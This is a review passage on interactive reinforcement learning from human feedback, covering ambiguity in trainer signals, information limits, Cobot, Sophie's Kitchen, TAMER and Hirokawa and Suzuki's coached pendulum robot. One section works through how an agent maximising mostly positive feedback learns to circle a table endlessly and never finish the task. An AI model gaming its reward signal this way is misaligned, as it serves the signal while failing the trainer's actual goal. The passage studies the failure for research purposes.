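# Ambiguous and graded human feedback in interactive reinforcement learning

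## Human feedback as a training signal, and how it can be ambiguous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which decisions lead to high rewards. In most applications, an engineer writes the rule that determines the rewards before training starts. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, the trainer, watches the agent learn and reacts by pressing a plus or minus button, giving a score, saying "good", or frowning. The engineer then doesn't have to write a reward rule, which is often hard, and people who cannot program can teach the agent.

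Training on human feedback also means using human reactions where the learning method expects a number. These reactions are often unclear: they can come late, contradict each other, stop coming, or express something other than a judgment of the agent's behaviour. Researchers have therefore proposed ways for an agent to work out what the trainer meant before it changes its behaviour. One is the "self-referential processing" that Patrick Grüneberg and Kenji Suzuki described in 2012.

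### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action, and the environment responds. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The symbols below largely follow *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020). The example is a robot arm that carries a cup across a table.

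| Term | Symbol | Meaning | For the robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | s | The situation at one moment | Where the arm, the cup and the table's edge are |
| Action | a | What the agent does next | A small movement of the arm |
| Reward | R(s, a) | A number for taking action a in state s | +10 when the cup arrives, −50 when it falls |
| Policy | π(s, a) | The probability that the agent picks a in s | Move slowly three times in four |
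| Discount factor | γ, from 0 to 1 | How much later rewards count | With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third |
| Value | V(s) | The discounted reward the agent can expect from s if it follows its policy | High in mid-table, lower near the edge |
| Action-value | Q(s, a) | The same expectation if the agent takes a first | Lower for a fast movement near the edge |
| Advantage | A(s, a) | How much better a is than the policy's average in s | Positive for a careful movement |

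Much of the later argument depends on the advantage, which *RLinf-VLA*, a framework for training robot-control models, defines in the usual way as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) (*RLinf-VLA* (2025)). Suppose a robot arm has one last movement to make, worth 8 if slow and 4 if fast. A policy that moves slowly three times in four has the value 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, so the slow movement has an advantage of +1 and the fast one −3. Once the arm has learned to move slowly every time, the value rises to 8 and the advantage of the slow movement drops to 0. The slow movement is still worth 8, but that is now the average. A trainer who praises good movements will therefore keep praising it after a trainer who praises improvement has stopped.

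### What changes when a person gives the signal

A programmed reward function returns a number immediately at every step, and it returns the same number for the same behaviour unless the designer builds in chance. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the reward function, which a designer defines for a particular environment, from evaluative advice, which comes from someone who observes the agent.

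Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people always respond to an action after some delay, and that the response may concern a single state or a whole sequence of them. Deciding which earlier behaviour a signal refers to is the problem of credit assignment. Observers also tire. In the studies they review, people gave less feedback as time went on, and some stopped once the agent had learned the task. An agent that depended on a human reward at every step would have to wait for it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this is one reason many systems gather human judgements separately from the agent's practice instead of using them directly as rewards.

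Even if the trainer responds promptly and never tires, the designer must still decide how the agent should interpret the feedback. Najar and Chetouani find several interpretations in the literature. Some designers treat "good" as a reward, which the agent adds to its other rewards and plans to get more of. Others treat it as a judgement of the action's value, which already takes later consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to add them up. Others treat it as evidence about the policy, that is, about which action the trainer considers right. The same button press can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on the designer's choice, which the trainer doesn't see.

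People can convey much more than approval and disapproval. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies their feedback along nine dimensions. A person may intend to evaluate the agent, instruct it or describe something to it, or may not intend to teach it at all, as with a facial expression or a brain signal. An evaluation may be absolute ("that was good") or relative ("that was better than the last one"). It may be binary, have a handful of levels, or fall on a continuous range.

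Recent systems mix these types of feedback. *MAVRL* (2026) learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals, and its experiments in simple grid worlds used one demonstration with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. The types also differ in how far they narrow down what the trainer wants. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measured which reward functions remained possible after each type of feedback. Demonstrations were especially effective at narrowing these down when feedback was scarce. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

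A trainer can give a single "good", "bad" or "4 out of 5" with little effort. This feedback judges what the agent did without naming a better action, so the agent must still find one by trial and error. Much about the judgement itself can also remain unclear.

### Five kinds of ambiguity

Metz and colleagues describe a piece of feedback as linking a value to a target, which is some stretch or aspect of behaviour. A translation step produces both from the raw measurement, which may be a button press, a sentence or a grimace. This description helps show where things can go wrong. The field has no settled vocabulary for teaching signals, as Najar and Chetouani complain, so the five names that follow are just plain labels.

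*Target* ambiguity is uncertainty about which behaviour the trainer means. Delay causes some of it, because a "bad" that arrives two seconds late could refer to any movement made in that time. But even a perfectly timed signal can be ambiguous, because one movement has many features. Metz and colleagues give the example of a person who rates a whole episode but has only one striking part in mind.

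With *standard* ambiguity, the agent knows which behaviour the trainer judged but not what the trainer compared it with. The comparison could be with a flawless performance, the agent's previous attempt, or what the trainer has come to expect. Research has not produced a simple rule. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite one study in which people gave more positive feedback when they noticed the agent improving, and another in which praise faded as the agent took up the behaviour they wanted. In both cases, the feedback depends partly on the agent's current policy, so "good" may mean something different later in training than it did earlier. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also counts shifting feedback among the things that change while an agent trains.

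*Strength* ambiguity is uncertainty about how good or bad an action was. A two-button interface records the same feedback for a spilt drop and a smashed cup. Graded feedback is the obvious remedy, but a "3" is also ambiguous if one trainer's 3 is another's 4. Sometimes the decision to react at all is a clue to strength. Metz and colleagues suggest that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down indicates a strong reaction, since a user with a mild opinion would probably not have bothered.

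*Silence* ambiguity arises when the trainer gives no signal. Designers can read this as tacit agreement, but it can equally mean that the trainer disapproves and sees no point in saying so again, is undecided, thinks the lesson is over, or has stepped away.

Finally, *code* ambiguity is uncertainty about what the signal means. Designers usually set the meanings in advance, for example with a green button for good and a red button for bad. Najar and Chetouani note that this requires someone with programming skills to define the signals for each new task, and that it prevents trainers from using the words or gestures that come naturally to them. Without a fixed code, the agent has to learn whether a raised hand means "stop", "well done" or nothing. Even a familiar word can be ambiguous, since "good" can be a verdict on the last step or encouragement to take the next one.

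### Contradictions and plain errors

Any of the five kinds of ambiguity can produce contradictory feedback, so it is not a sixth kind. Suppose a learner receives "bad" for a movement and, ten minutes later, "good" for the same movement. The first verdict may have been about the movement's speed and the second about its steady grip (target). The trainer may have compared it with a perfect movement the first time and a clumsy one the second (standard). The movement may be so close to the border between acceptable and unacceptable that the trainer could judge it either way (strength). Two people may have taken turns as trainer and used the same word differently (code). If the conflict is between "bad" and no reaction, the trainer may have looked away (silence).

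Or the trainer pressed the wrong button.

Researchers who simulate imperfect trainers separate some of these causes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses separate models for random variation, short-sighted judgement, mistakes, skipped questions and near-ties. Only the mistake model represents error in the strict sense, and it flips 10% of the verdicts in a mild setting and 20% in a harsher one. A skipped question is a form of silence, and a near-tie is a verdict whose strength is too close to the threshold to call.

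The distinction matters in practice because collecting more feedback averages out independent errors but does not remove ambiguity. If a trainer presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the majority of three verdicts on the same movement is wrong only 2.8% of the time. *CleanRM* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that a single error rate fits every case. The preference is clear when a language model's answer breaks an explicit instruction, but feedback varies more when the choice is between practical help and empathy, where both answers can be reasonable. A designer who assumes a single error rate will treat some of this legitimate disagreement as carelessness.

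### One "bad" and three possible faults

The robot arm carries the cup fast, high above the table and near the edge, and the trainer says "bad". In this example, the trainer objects to exactly one of these three faults, and the arm's initial probabilities are 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for height and 0.2 for the edge. The trainer sometimes makes mistakes, saying "bad" with probability 0.9 after a movement with the disliked fault and with probability 0.1 after a movement without it.

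Bayes' rule says how to update. For each fault, multiply its prior probability by the probability that it gives to the signal, then divide by the sum of these products over all the faults. This movement has all three faults, so each of them predicts "bad" with probability 0.9. The sum is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the new probability for speed is

0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.5.

The same calculation leaves height at 0.3 and the edge at 0.2. The factor 0.9 cancels because all three faults share it, and any other shared factor would cancel too. Ten more "bad"s for the same movement would therefore leave these values unchanged.

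The signal is still useful because it is good evidence that the movement was unacceptable. But it does not show which part of the movement to change. If the learning method makes the entire movement less likely, the arm may stop using that speed and height even when the trainer has no objection to them.

A different movement does help. Suppose the arm now carries the cup slowly, but still high and near the edge. The probability of "bad" is then 0.1 under the speed hypothesis, but still 0.9 under the other two.

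| | Speed | Height | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After "bad" for fast, high and near the edge | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| If the slow movement then draws "bad" | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| If the slow movement then draws "good" | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The trainer's vocabulary is the same in both trials. The arm has made a movement for which the hypotheses predict different reactions. The arm could also ask the trainer directly, although questions try the trainer's patience. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) allows its agents at most one clarifying question per ambiguous task, and leaves mechanisms for detecting conflicting feedback to future work.

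The example also simplifies the problem by assuming that the arm is already set up to treat "bad" as a verdict and that the trainer's standard of comparison is known. If the standard might be either a perfect movement or the arm's previous attempt, the arm has to track six combinations instead of three.

### How much one signal can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any single signal can convey. Its unit, the bit, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An error-free binary signal can carry at most 1 bit. If errors flip a fraction p of the signals at random, the ceiling falls to 1 − H(p), where

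H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

With 10% errors, H(p) is about 0.47, so the capacity falls by nearly half, to about 0.53 bits. With 20% errors, about 0.28 bits remain, and with 50%, the signal carries no information. The formula assumes that both verdicts are equally prone to error, which may not be true. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats an automated judge as a noisy binary signal and considers false positives and false negatives separately.

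These are upper limits, and the cup example shows how far below them a signal can fall. The arm's starting probabilities contain about 1.49 bits of uncertainty about the fault, more than one binary verdict could remove even without errors. The first "bad" removed none of that uncertainty. The verdict on the slow movement removed 0.53 bits on average, the most a binary signal with 10% errors can remove, because the movement split the starting probabilities evenly, with 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for the other two faults together.

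Lopsided feedback also reduces the information in each signal. A trainer who says "good" to nine out of ten movements conveys at most 0.47 bits per signal, even if they make no mistakes. This is a realistic concern because Metz and colleagues report that people tend to give more positive than negative ratings. If the trainer deliberately uses silence as a third verdict, the maximum rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, but silence due to inattention adds no information about the movement.

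An error-free scale with five levels can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, which is more than twice the binary ceiling. The extra levels help only if the trainer uses them consistently. If a trainer chooses arbitrarily between 4 and 5 for any good movement and between 1 and 2 for any bad one, and gives a 3 to the rest, they make only three distinctions, so the ceiling is 1.58 bits. With enough errors, a finer scale can convey less than a coarse one. If a trainer gives the intended score half of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, the ceiling drops to 0.32 bits, less than that of a two-button trainer with 10% errors. This is a harsh case, since most real trainers probably miss by one level rather than at random.

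Metz and colleagues suspect that a smaller set of options may make feedback more consistent because the options are easier to tell apart, but they do not present this as a measured result.

Even consistent scores can also leave it unclear which fault the trainer is penalizing. If the trainer would give a 1 for any of the three faults, a "1 out of 5" for the fast, high movement near the edge gives the arm no more information than "bad" did. If the trainer gives a 1 for going near the edge and a 3 for speed or height, the arm can identify the edge as the problem, but only when it already has a model of how this trainer scores.

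## 2001–2009: Evidence that people do not use approval as a reward

Early designers of interactive learning agents mostly fed a person's approval into the algorithm in place of the programmed reward and changed nothing else. Several borrowed clicker training, in which an animal trainer pairs the click of a small device with treats until the click works as a reward by itself. By 2002, researchers had tried this on robotic and simulated dogs. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, object that most of this work treats the trainer as just another part of the environment and assumes that people give feedback in the way the algorithm expects.

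A reward is expected to refer to something that has already happened, follow a fixed rule, and keep coming for as long as the agent does well. Researchers got early records of whether people give approval this way from two agents, a character in an online chat community and a simulated cook.

### Cobot and its 254 trainers

*Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users moved between rooms, chatted and typed actions such as hugging each other. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. It had answered users' questions there since 1999, and in May 2000 its designers also let it act on its own initiative and learn from users' reactions.

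Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start either of two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which users join in if they share a feeling), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted everyday gestures such as a hug or a spank, but gave them less weight. The algorithm credited all feedback to Cobot's most recent choice. Cobot was also still answering questions in the old way, and when users occasionally rewarded an answer, the algorithm credited the reward to an unrelated topic or roll call.

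Cobot learned separate values for each user and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) explain in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a longer account of the same experiment, that users' tastes differed too much for a single policy. They also expected a few enthusiasts to do far more than their share of the training, and did not want those people to decide how Cobot treated everyone else.

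They were right about the enthusiasts. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward or punishment events from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of them, 218 gave 20 events or fewer. One person, "User M", gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. For most users, Cobot had too little feedback to learn from and chose almost at random. For User M, it learned to start a roll call 99% of the time, which matched M's rewards. For "User S", it learned to comment on the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen at random.

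Yet the average reward, the usual measure of success, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues found that the total strength of all feedback, regardless of sign, also fell, which suggests that users were not simply growing dissatisfied. They propose two causes. Users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them in August. And once Cobot behaved as a user wished, the user saw no need to keep saying so. As evidence for the second cause, they point to Users M and S, who both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned what they liked. But boredom with the training could also have reduced their feedback.

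Whatever the cause, the decline creates a problem for an agent that treats approval as a reward. Suppose a user always wants a roll call, rewards every one with +1 at first, and later rewards only one in five. If the agent records each silence as a reward of 0, the average reward for a roll call will fall from 1 to 0.2, although the user's opinion has not changed. The agent could then come to prefer another action that the user likes less but has only just begun to praise.

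### What 18 people tried to teach Sophie

Thomaz and her colleagues could look more closely at what trainers meant because they had 18 people train the same agent on the same task in a laboratory, then interviewed them. The agent, Sophie, is a simulated robot that must bake a cake in a video game called *Sophie's Kitchen*. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To succeed, it must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game has about 10,000 states. Disaster states, such as eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1.

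Participants trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well it then baked on its own. On average, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, so they were not all beginners. They could not give commands, but at any moment they could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1, so the feedback was graded. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was "about" that object. The learning algorithm ignored which object they clicked on. The researchers had added this option only to find out what trainers had in mind.

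Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of each action-value and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The learning rate α determines how much one experience changes the estimate. Thomaz and colleagues set α to 0.3 and γ to 0.75. If all the estimates start at 0, a reward of +1 raises the estimate for the latest action to 0.3.

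Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon on the shelf. The trainer clicks on the empty bowl and sends +1, meaning "take that one next", but the algorithm raises its estimate of the value of putting down the spoon.

Trainers often used object rewards to guide Sophie's next action, even though the instructions described rewards as feedback. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object that Sophie had used last. In a stricter test, Thomaz and colleagues looked at rewards for the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. They interpreted these rewards as guidance because there was nothing about the object to praise yet, and 15 of the 18 participants gave at least one. In the interviews, many said they had used object rewards to show Sophie what to use next. Others said they had not understood what object rewards meant to the agent, so confusion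 may explain some of the odd clicks. The interface may also have encouraged guidance, since clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it. But with a plain slider, the researchers could not have distinguished a reward for the next action from a reward for the last one.

Second, people preferred to praise. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Sophie's improvement does not fully explain this, because most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the agent was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also consider that trainers may have stopped punishing Sophie because they thought it had no effect. Q-learning changes a number after a punishment, but Sophie does not visibly react.

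By the formula in the previous section, a 70–30 split lowers the maximum information in an error-free signal only from 1 bit to about 0.88. The split does more harm when an agent adds up the praise, as the circuit example below shows.

Finally, the participants changed how they taught as they came to understand the learner. They gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although early rewards help a Q-learning agent more than late ones. Several said they had realised that their feedback was working, even without an immediate response. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements, which is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside. They also noticed that object rewards made no difference, and many stopped using them.

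It also appears to contradict the findings from Cobot, whose trainers gave less feedback over time. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, treat this decline as the general tendency and attribute it to boredom and fatigue. Differences between the settings may explain some of the conflict. Sophie's trainers had a single paid session and could end it once they were satisfied, so the data could not show whether they would have stopped giving feedback after the agent succeeded. Cobot's trainers were volunteers who could gradually stop participating over five months while the agent kept acting.

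All but one of the participants taught Sophie to bake the cake, so treating approval as a reward can work. But the strategy a person chose greatly affected how long the training took, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page.

### A separate button for guidance, and "undo"

People were using one channel for two purposes, so the next version of the game gave them two channels. The left mouse button still sent feedback, while a right click on an object meant "pay attention to this". If the trainer right-clicked before Sophie's next action, the algorithm tried to choose an action that involved the object. This can greatly narrow the search. At the start, for example, Sophie stands at the shelf with all five objects and can pick up any of them or turn in either of two directions. A right click on the spoon reduces these seven possible actions to one, picking up the spoon.

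Thomaz's (2006) doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, tested whether guidance improves learning. First, an expert trained 20 agents, some with guidance and some without, following a strict protocol to find the largest benefit possible. Then ordinary players trained Sophie under the same two conditions. Thomaz compared measures such as failed attempts and the first success, and found that guidance improved learning in both tests. The second test is more relevant here because the expert already knew what the algorithm needed.

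She also tried to get trainers to give guidance when it was most useful. In one version, Sophie looked from one candidate object to another before acting, which showed the trainer that it had not chosen an action. Trainers then gave more guidance when Sophie had many actions to choose from and less when it had few. They had already been adapting to the learner, and the gaze gave them better information for doing so.

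Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that, because trainers use praise and criticism differently, an agent should not treat them as mirror images. The modified Sophie responded to criticism with an "undo" behaviour. After a negative signal, it lowered its estimate of its last action's value and reversed the action where it could. If it had picked up the eggs and the trainer disapproved, it put them down again. This returned it to the earlier state with a lower estimate for picking up the eggs, so it was likely to try something else. Some actions, such as adding flour to the bowl, have no opposite, so Sophie could not undo them.

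MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper *Teachable Robots*, reports that Sophie learned faster with undo. Thomaz's thesis also concludes that treating praise and criticism differently can make learning more efficient and robust. But faster learning doesn't explain why trainers had preferred praise. Undo may help because trainers see that criticism works and use it more, or because Sophie gets another try where it went wrong.

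In both changes, the designer fixes what each signal means. A right click always means guidance, and a negative signal always means that the last action was wrong. If a trainer says "bad" because Sophie is about to do something foolish, Sophie undoes the last action, which may have been fine.

### TAMER: predict the trainer instead of collecting praise

Thomaz and her colleagues kept the standard algorithm and mainly changed the signals trainers could give with the mouse. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone instead kept plain positive and negative signals and changed the algorithm so that the agent no longer tried to maximize approval over time. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes this method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), and the assumptions about trainers behind it.

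The most important assumption is that a trainer's verdict already takes the future into account. A person teaching checkers may object to a move that loses no piece now but will cause trouble later. If trainers judge this way, the agent does not need to add up later feedback to evaluate a move. It only has to predict what the trainer would say about each move. The task then becomes supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and the trainer supplies the labels.

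Write H(s, a) for the signal that the trainer would give to action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the agent's prediction of it. TAMER then repeats four steps:

1. The agent computes Ĥ(s, a) for every action available in the current state.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. When a signal h arrives, the agent spreads it over the actions that the trainer may have been reacting to.
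4. It compares h with its prediction for this mixture of actions and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

If no signal arrives, the agent skips the last two steps, so its predictions stay the same. When a satisfied trainer stops praising an action, the agent's prediction for that action therefore does not fall. A Q-learning agent would instead count the silence as a reward of 0.

The third step deals with delay. Knox and colleagues base it on a 1984 study in which the psychologist William Hockley measured how long people took to search a display and press a button. Almost nobody responds in the first 0.3 seconds, most responses come soon afterwards, and a few take much longer. A gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28 has roughly this form. Each action's share of credit is the area under the curve over the time the action took up.

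Suppose the robot arm with the cup starts a new movement every half-second, and the trainer says "bad" just as a movement ends. The table below shows the credit each movement receives if the curve starts at 0.3 seconds. The last column shows how much each prediction changes if h is −1, all the predictions start at 0, the model stores a separate number for each movement, and the step size is 0.5.

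| When the movement took place | Share of credit | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 seconds before the signal | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 to 1 second before | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| 1 to 1.5 seconds before | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| 1.5 to 2 seconds before | 0.06 | −0.03 |

The agent attributes most of the negative feedback to the second-latest movement. If the trainer was reacting to the movement before that, the agent has penalized the wrong one. This error is temporary, because the two movements will also occur in other combinations, where the wrongly penalized one will receive better feedback. Grüneberg and Suzuki's coached robot, discussed in the next section, has its own delay window for this problem.

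Spreading credit over time helps with only one part of target ambiguity. It indicates roughly which movement the trainer meant, but not whether the trainer disliked its speed, height or closeness to the edge.

Knox and colleagues also expect the trainer's standard to change over time. Someone who teaches a dog to touch a circle on a wall first rewards it for approaching the wall, then only for touching the wall, then only for touching it higher up. Because the trainer rewards improvement, the same performance earns less praise as the dog gets better. TAMER gives more weight to recent signals, so old standards gradually fade from the model. Later algorithms treat the feedback as an advantage from the start.

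Knox and colleagues cite the decline in Cobot's feedback as evidence for a moving standard. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because trainers would give less praise not only if they raised their standards, but also if they were bored, or were satisfied and saw no need to comment. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their assumptions about trainers experimentally.

They did have a promising result in Tetris, where the player fits falling pieces into complete lines. They compared their agents with published programs that had learned without a trainer.

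| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best result | Games needed for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

In 2009, a TAMER agent taught by a human trainer played reasonably well by its third game, when most of the automatic methods were still playing at random. Three of the four automatic methods later did far better, one of them by a factor of almost 9,000. TAMER produced a usable policy within minutes, but its eventual performance was limited by what the trainer could recognise and reward.

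The Tetris result supports predicting the trainer's feedback, but not the credit curve. A new piece comes about every two seconds, which gives a trainer time to judge each placement separately, so there is little need to divide credit among several placements.

This version of TAMER also did not reflect the main lesson from Sophie's Kitchen, because it credited only past actions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner objects to what the dog is about to do, not to the staring. They did not yet know how to divide a signal between what the agent had done and what it was about to do. A later redesign, in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, accepts feedback on both. Part of the aim is safety, because a robot that can learn from disapproval of what it intends to do can learn to avoid a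 disaster without first going through one.

### How praise can teach an agent never to finish

TAMER considers only the next feedback signal. Knox and Stone later found that if an agent instead tries to maximise the sum of feedback over time, and the feedback is mostly positive, it can learn to go round in circles and never finish the task.

Suppose a robot is three steps from a door. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door, and the session ends when the robot reaches it. From the same starting point, the robot can also walk a four-step circuit around a table. The trainer wants to be encouraging, so gives +1 for each of the first three steps, which look purposeful, and −1 for the fourth, which returns the robot to its starting point. Three of the four signals are positive, close to the share that Sophie received.

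With a discount factor of 0.9, the path to the door is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

One lap of the circuit is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 = 1.981, which is less. But the robot can walk another lap, and then another, each worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 times as much as the one before. The total is

1.981 / (1 − 0.6561) ≈ 5.76.

So a robot that maximises its discounted reward will circle the table and ignore the door. The punishment on the fourth step doesn't stop it, because that step also leads to the start of another lap, whose rewards outweigh the punishment.

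The result depends on how much later rewards count:

| Discount factor γ | Path to the door | Endless circuit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.73 | Door |
| 0.54 | 1.83 | 1.83 | About equal |
| 0.75 | 2.31 | 2.77 | Circuit |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.76 | Circuit |

The agent prefers circling when γ is above about 0.54, the value at which γ + γ² + γ³ = 1 and the next lap is worth just enough to offset the −1. Sophie's discount factor of 0.75 is above this threshold, yet 17 of 18 people taught Sophie to bake the cake, so mostly positive feedback doesn't make circling inevitable. The example also keeps the trainer's reactions fixed, whereas a real trainer would probably notice the circling after a few laps and stop praising.

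The problem arises because the trainer and the agent interpret zero differently. In a task that can end, positive rewards give a reward-maximising agent a reason to continue, and negative rewards give it a reason to stop. Trainers who say "good" rarely mean that they want the task to last longer. If the designer subtracts 1 from every signal in the example, the path to the door is worth 0 and the circuit is worth about −4.24, so the robot goes to the door, even though the trainer's ranking of the individual steps hasn't changed. But the designer can't subtract 1 in every case, because if a trainer criticises a lot, the agent could learn to end the session as soon as possible, even by failing.

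A low discount factor is safer, and TAMER in effect sets it to 0. At the last step of the circuit, a TAMER agent compares the predicted −1 with the predictions for its other actions, and later laps can't make up for the −1. The agent may still not find the door, however. At the starting point, the first step towards the door and the first step of the circuit are both predicted to earn +1, so the trainer has to break the tie by praising the step towards the door more.

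## 2010–2014: A coached robot that checks feedback against its own record

TAMER ignores the sum of future rewards and relies on the trainer to think ahead. In *Coaching to Enhance the Online Behavior Learning of a Robotic Agent*, Hirokawa and Suzuki (2010) of the University of Tsukuba in Japan describe a method they call coaching, in which the agent maximises that sum using a reward function built from the trainer's signals. The trainer watches a robot practise and says "good" or "bad", and the robot revises its reward function as it learns. Hirokawa and Suzuki contrast this with teaching, in which someone has to supply an adequate evaluation function beforehand. A coached agent learns that function together with the behaviour, and they regard it as an internal model of the trainer.

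In 2012, the philosopher Patrick Grüneberg joined Suzuki in using this robot as a test case for a theory of subjectivity. In *A lesson from subjective computing*, they argue that the robot does not simply obey feedback, because it first checks each signal against its record of earlier ones. They call this self-referential processing.

### A pendulum that trial and error could not lift

The most detailed account of the method is Masakazu Hirokawa's (廣川) doctoral dissertation in Japanese, *人間機械系の相互作用特性の理解に基づく行動学習支援に関する研究*. In its experiments, a robot arm holds a pendulum that starts out hanging straight down. The arm has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up momentum, bring it up, and keep it within 5° of upright. The agent observes only the pendulum's angle and speed of rotation, and learns how to move one joint of the upper arm.

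This is hard for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which begins with random movements and learns nothing until one of them earns a reward. Hirokawa tested the same agent with three reward functions, which gave some reward in every position, only in certain regions, or only at the target. When only the target earned a reward, the agent had still not managed the task after 100 attempts. It learned far more efficiently when every position earned something, because the reward from even a small early swing then indicated which way to go. But to write such a function, an engineer must know in advance how much each position is worth.

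In coaching, the trainer supplies these values during practice. The trainer can praise small swings at first and larger ones later, until the rewards rise gradually from the hanging position to the upright one. Hirokawa chose the two signals "good" and "bad" because people can give them quickly and use them for any task in which they can tell good behaviour from bad.

Hirokawa and Suzuki (廣川 and 鈴木, 2010) describe a tablet with a camera that the group built for real robots in *透過型デバイスを用いたコーチングによるロボットの学習支援*. The trainer sees the robot through the screen and draws a circle or a cross over it with a pen. Software recognises the mark and sends the feedback to the robot.

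### Finding the behaviour that the trainer meant

The signal goes through two checks before it reaches the reward function. Causality detection identifies the behaviour the signal refers to, and error detection compares the signal with earlier ones for similar behaviour. Hirokawa took the idea partly from research on animal and human learning, in which rewards work better when they come soon after the behaviour and less well when they are inconsistent.

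To find out how late a signal can be, he asked four men in their twenties to watch a continuous movement and respond when they recognised a particular sequence. They all responded within a second. Grüneberg and Suzuki report delays of 300 to 800 milliseconds, so the agent links each signal to what it was doing between 0.8 and 0.3 seconds earlier. If the trainer says "good" at 5.0 seconds, the agent applies the praise to its behaviour from 4.2 to 4.7 seconds.

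Unlike TAMER, which spreads credit along a curve, this window cuts off credit sharply. In the earlier example of an arm making half-second movements, the window covers 0.2 seconds of the latest movement and 0.3 seconds of the one before. Movements before those two get no credit, whereas TAMER's curve gave them about a quarter of it.

A pendulum moving at 360° per second makes half a turn within the half-second window, so one "good" can cover every position from horizontal on one side to horizontal on the other. If a trainer needs 1.2 seconds to react, the window misses the intended moment altogether. Hirokawa warns that women and people of other ages may have different delays from the four men he tested. Grüneberg and Suzuki note that the agent could in principle learn the window, but it was fixed in the experiment.

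### Comparing signals and updating the reward

Hirokawa describes two versions of the next step. In the simpler one, the agent divides the pendulum's possible states into cells. After a signal, it collects the states from the time window and fits a probability distribution to them, Pᵢ(x), which is high for states x that are typical of what the trainer saw. It then combines the distributions from several recent signals:

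r(x) = minimum over recent signals i of e^(−τ/T) Pᵢ(x)

Here r(x) is the reward for state x, τ is the time since the signal, and T sets how fast old signals fade. Because the agent takes the minimum, a state gets a large reward only if every signal in the comparison supports it.

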